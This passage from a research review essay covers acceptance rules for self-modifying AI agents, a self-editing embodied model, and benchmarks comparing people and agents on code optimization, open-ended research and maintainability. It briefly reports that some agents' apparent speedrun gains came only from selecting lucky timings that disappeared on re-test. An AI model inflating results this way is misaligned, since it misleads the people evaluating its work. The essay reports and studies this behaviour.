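| 40% | 0.100 | 0.024 | +0.076 |
| 20% | 0.050 | 0.032 | +0.018 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.036 | −0.011 |
| 5% | 0.0125 | 0.038 | −0.0255 |

A negative number means only that harm hasn't been ruled out, because the formula counts every difference on the successful tasks as a loss, though some may be gains. The pattern is still real, because as an agent improves, it has fewer failures to repair and more successes to lose.

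A rule based on the formula therefore can't approve changes to an agent whose success rate is already above a certain limit. If δ is 0.05 and tasks either succeed or fail, that limit is about 95%, because above it even repairing every failure wouldn't outweigh the assumed loss. Measurement error lowers the limit further. Cai and colleagues show that a rule can approve changes above the limit by measuring how much each change loses on the successful tasks instead of assuming the worst case.

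Smaller gains take more testing to confirm. PACE accepts a change after eight straight wins. If a change breaks nothing and raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, eight wins take about 40 tasks. If it raises the rate from 98% to 99%, eight wins take about 800 tasks, because the two versions give the same result on nearly every task.

Cai and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Let *u* be the distance between the agent's average score and a perfect one. They construct a case in which any reliable test needs, on average, at least *Z*/(10*u*) runs of the new version to reject a harmful change. *Z* stays fixed as *u* shrinks, which is possible if flawed answers still earn partial credit. This minimum is only 20 runs when *Z* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.001, but it doubles each time *u* halves. The test they propose for this case needs more runs than the minimum, and its numbers of tasks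 and runs grow roughly as 1/*u*².

The theory also explains when the gains from accepted changes add up. If a test guarantees that each change improves on the previous version by some minimum amount, the total gain is at least the sum of those minimums, even if the changes interact. But the conditions are hard to meet in practice. The chances of a wrong decision also add up, so each test must be stricter in a longer run. The search needs fresh measurements after every accepted change. The tasks must also represent what users ask for, because a test can't guarantee behaviour that it doesn't cover.

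### Good changes that strict rules reject

Cai and colleagues also tried a strict rule on 288 real edits that a model proposed to an agent's Python harness. The agent solved problems from DS-1000, a benchmark of short data-science programs. They tested each edit on 48 problems. The rule required confidence that the edit would add at least 0.05 to the overall score through the failed tasks, and that results on the other tasks wouldn't change by more than 0.50 on average, a very loose limit.

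Only two of the 288 edits passed. The researchers then retested the edits on other problems, with three new runs of each version per problem, and about 95 (33%) appeared to meet both requirements, including the two that had passed. If those estimates are right, the rule accepted only about 2% of the good edits. But the estimates are rough. For edits the model wrote independently, the share that met the requirements could plausibly be from 14% to 65%.

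The researchers looked more closely at three rejected edits and found, with 95% confidence, that one raised the success rate on the new problems by at least 5.6 percentage points. In the original test, its estimated gain in score from the failed tasks was 0.146, but with only 48 problems the true gain could have been as low as 0.038, so the rule rejected it.

Such a rule accepts very few unhelpful changes, but also very few good ones. That may be acceptable if proposals are easy to produce and a mistake would do lasting harm. But a search that accepts two of 288 edits makes little progress, and in this case testing each edit on more problems would probably have helped more than trying more edits.

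In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested strict acceptance rules on a model that edits its own parameters instead of its harness. The model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Between "days" of work, it has a "night" to study its failures and try edits. It compares each edited version with the current one on the same tasks, and treats a difference within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping an edit, the model must test it on 256 tasks that it couldn't use during the night.

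Over the four reported nights, the model kept one edit. It had noticed that many of its replies hit the length limit before naming an action, which wasted the step. On the second night, its first edits had no clear effect. It then reversed the direction of one and made it stronger, and five tests showed clearly fewer wasted steps. The reserved tasks showed a drop of 6.3 percentage points.

On tasks that weren't used on any night, the drop was 6.4 points. The gain didn't shrink in this final test, though one would expect it to on tasks that weren't used to choose the edit. The model also completed 45.2% of its tasks, up from 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2).

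The other three nights ended with no change. On the fourth night, the model appeared to complete more tasks in its own tests after an edit, though the gain never exceeded two standard errors. The reserved tasks showed no improvement, and the model withdrew the edit. A rule that accepted any edit that raised the score would probably have kept it. Smaller models with 4 and 9 billion parameters had one night each and kept no edits, and a model with 2 billion completed too few tasks to begin.

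Fan and colleagues describe the result as stable, continual self-improvement. The evidence supports stability better than continual improvement, since only one gain occurred in four nights and two further nights failed to add to it. The reserved tasks also come from a pool of only 300, so later nights will mostly reuse the same ones, and after enough nights an edit could pass on those tasks by luck too.

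## Where changes designed by people remain better

An acceptance rule can only filter proposed changes, so it also matters who designs them. Several groups have compared people and models on the same tasks, mostly in machine learning. Models now do better on short tasks with a clear score and plenty of room for improvement. People still do better on longer efforts to improve code that others have already optimized, and on research that no single score can measure. They are probably also better at keeping software easy to change.

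### Early comparisons

METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. A program scores every solution, so researchers can compare agents with human experts under the same time limits. The experts did better than the agents when the time limit was long, though the agents did better when it was short. METR (2026) sees the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of research papers.

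Even if an agent achieves more than a person for $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR suggests that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly run out of them, while people go on finding others.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could repeat improvements that people had already made. They used past records from the nanoGPT speedrun contest. In each of 19 tasks, an agent started from the code behind one record and tried to match the next. If *t*₀ is the training time of the old record, *t*₁ that of the next human record and *t* the agent's, the score is

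(*t*₀ − *t*) / (*t*₀ − *t*₁).

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it from 10 to 9.5, the agent has recovered 25% of the human speed-up.

Without hints, no agent achieved more than 20% of the gain on average. The researchers then gave the agents hints that described the next record's changes in pseudocode (an outline in simplified code), in prose, and as a short paper. Even with all three hints, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 46%. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted the complex changes and introduced bugs.

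### Anthropic's training-code task

Newer models have done far better on a similar task, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small model, and Claude has to make the code as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

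This is strong evidence that models have overtaken people on short optimization tasks, but the figures are Anthropic's own. The company also warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up this much. The task runs on CPUs, according to Prime Intellect, while large models train on GPUs or similar chips. The human figure covers only a day's work. In RE-Bench, people gained on agents when both had more time, so a researcher with a month might get well past a 4-times speed-up, though 52 times would be hard to match.

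In another Anthropic experiment, people and agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matches the weaker model's own performance, and 100% matches that of the stronger model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

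Models can also do useful work that people never get round to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

### Outside tests on optimized code

The closest outside tests use the nanoGPT speedrun, which is harder because people have been optimizing its code since 2024. METR compares agents and people there by "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than an agent for the same money. METR estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to cut training time by a further 1%. It then ran six agents starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds.

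The horizons, meaning the spending up to which each agent kept up with people, ranged from $0 to $3,000. People's improvements cost $2,500 per 1%, so even the best agent kept up only for the first 1.2% or so. For $10,000, roughly what METR was prepared to spend on each run, people would have gained about 4%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from picking out lucky timings, and they disappeared when METR re-tested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the best models' contributions.

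The estimate of the human cost is rough, and it favours people because it covers only labour, while computing made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR also admits that its agents probably ran too many experiments, but it doubts that cheaper runs would change the result much, because they would be unlikely to raise the agents' highest speed-up.

In Prime Intellect's step-counting version of the contest, the best human entry needed 2,600 steps, compared with 3,290 for the agents' starting code. No model matched it:

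| Model | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The gap is closing. Fable 5 did more than twice as well as Opus 4.8, one of the two best models in METR's test, so it would probably have a longer expenditure horizon too. But the table shows only each model's best run, usually out of at least three. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they had more time, could build on one another's entries, and may have used models themselves.

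Access to other people's entries seems to matter a lot. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment from May in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could see existing entries. After about 10,000 training runs between them, both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. In the August runs, without the internet and with much less time, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps. Prime Intellect also reports that on NanoGPT-Bench, a related test by the company Intology, agents with 2.7 days and no internet recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

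People may lead partly because their ideas are more original. METR sorted the contest's 77 records up to March 2026 by how deep their ideas were. Together the records made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a better library, account for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas for only about 1.5. So when the starting code is poor, an agent could achieve most of the gain without deep ideas. Originality seems to matter more later in the contest. A third of the records since January 2025 use ideas that people or agents invented for the contest, compared with one of the first 20 records.

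The contest's official history credits AI agents with four records, each shared with a person. METR rates none of the four as deep, though it says recent human records look much the same and four are too few to judge by. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. But agents have also beaten tuned GPU libraries, so heavily optimized code isn't always beyond models.

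### Research without a single score

In all of these tests, people had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. It took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a publishable paper, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

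The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents started in directions much like the authors' own, but then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

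Automated reviewers gave the agents many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, the new attempt failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers had also spent months on questions for which the agents had six days, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have achieved in the same time. Still, the agents failed because they didn't recognize that an approach wasn't working, not because they ran out of time or money, and the same mistake could do just as much harm when redesigning a large program.

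Anthropic has tested a smaller part of this judgement. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked newer and older models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

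### Extending the same code many times

A change can work today and still make later changes harder. When maintainers object to a working patch, this is often the reason. A benchmark that tests one change at a time can't detect this problem, so in 2026 several groups had agents change the same program repeatedly.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, with 196 steps in total, in which an agent builds a program from scratch and then repeatedly extends it. At each step, the agent sees the new requirements and its own code, but never the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python throughout the first version will later have to rewrite much of it.

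GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models and passed every test on 14.8% of the steps. No agent completed a whole problem. Passing every test is a severe standard because each step repeats the tests from all earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make every later step fail. If only the new tests count, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the steps, and it passed the tests of the main functions on 66.8%.

The researchers also measured how complexity builds up. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and each "if" adds one. A function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

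Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions weigh 20 each and the large one 200, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds five branches and 21 lines to the large function, its weight rises to 275 and erosion to 58%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it deteriorated faster. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline.

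The human projects were different programs, though, and the researchers didn't have people attempt the 36 problems. They also based some of their rules for verbose code on habits they had seen in agents, which makes agents look worse. Progress between models is uneven. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from existing projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks covers a stretch of a project's history, on average 233 days and 71 commits. One agent runs the later version's tests on the current code and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this up to 20 times. A later release of *SWE-CI* has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

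Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Even an agent that rarely breaks tests is likely to break one over a long task. If each of 20 rounds has an independent 6.7% chance of breaking a test, only 25% of tasks will finish with none broken. Developers break tests too, so these rates alone don't show that people would do better.

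Chen and colleagues compared the style of the agents' and developers' code on tasks the agents had solved. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code scored better than the developers' more often than not on Pylint's checks of conventions such as naming and line length. But all 20 models did worse than the developers on the maintainability index, a formula that includes cyclomatic complexity. Newer models from the same company always had higher overall scores on the benchmark, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026.

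Such formulas may miss what makes code hard to change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly measured how agent-written code affects later work. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and emptied the relevant functions in the base code. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers used its version only if it passed the existing tests. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once on the agent-written code and once on the developers' code. The table averages the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

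| Type of task | Tasks | Solved on human-written code | Solved on agent-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | 56.5% | 52.5% |
| New feature | 104 | 43.5% | 37.3% |
| Refactoring | 70 | 53.9% | 45.7% |
| New feature and refactoring | 22 | 28.4% | 21.6% |

Across all the experiments, 454 pairs of attempts had different outcomes, and in 64% of them the attempt on human-written code succeeded. Complexity and similar measures mostly didn't explain why. The best predictors were small differences in how the agent-written code checked its inputs and handled errors.

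Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design. Developers wrote the hidden tests for their own version of the code, so a fix built on a slightly different version might fail them without being worse. The models may also have seen the human-written code in training. The study measured only how well agents can build on agent-written code, and people might find that code easier or harder to work with.

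Results on the older speedrunning benchmark are similar. When Zhao and colleagues gave the o3-mini agent all the hints and made it build on its own code, it recovered about 60% of the first human speed-up, 20% of the second, and none of the third. It had recovered 60% of the second when it started from the human record.

There is less evidence from working teams. Patel and colleagues cite analyses of GitHub projects in which duplication and churn (how much code developers rewrite) rose as AI assistants spread, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the assistants caused the increase. Many staff at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though some disagree. Their view fits the improvement between models on *SWE-CI*, but it is an opinion from inside the company, and it can take years to learn how easy code is to maintain.

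### Who does better under which conditions

"Probably" in the table marks a judgement without a direct comparison between people and models.

| Condition | Who does better | Main evidence | Is the gap closing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Models on short tasks with one score; probably people on open questions | Anthropic: 52 times as fast, against 4 times for a person in a day. Kirgis and colleagues: authors rejected both papers | Models are already ahead where there is a score; unclear elsewhere |
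| Cost of a test | Probably models when tests are cheap, and people when each takes days | Karpathy's agent needed about 35 trials per success | Perhaps, as models get better at choosing experiments |
| Known bottleneck | About equal when a script reproduces the slowness; experts when the agent has to find it | SWE-fficiency: Claude Opus 4.6 slightly beat the expert on the middle task. SWE-Opt: experts' patches had a measurable effect on speed on 93% of tasks, agents' on at most 18% | Yes, and profilers help |
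| Quality of the existing code | Models on code with easy improvements left; people on most heavily optimized code | METR: agents were better value only up to $3,000 at most | Yes: Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, Opus 4.8 39% |
| Breadth of the change | Models on many single routines; probably people on redesigns | Agents' kernels beat the best library on eight of ten operations. Orlanski and colleagues: no agent completed a whole problem | Unclear; the Bun port succeeded, but the old version defined the right behaviour |
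| Length of maintenance | Probably people | Patel and colleagues: agents solved 4 to 8 points fewer tasks on agent-written code | Probably: newer models do better on *SWE-CI* |
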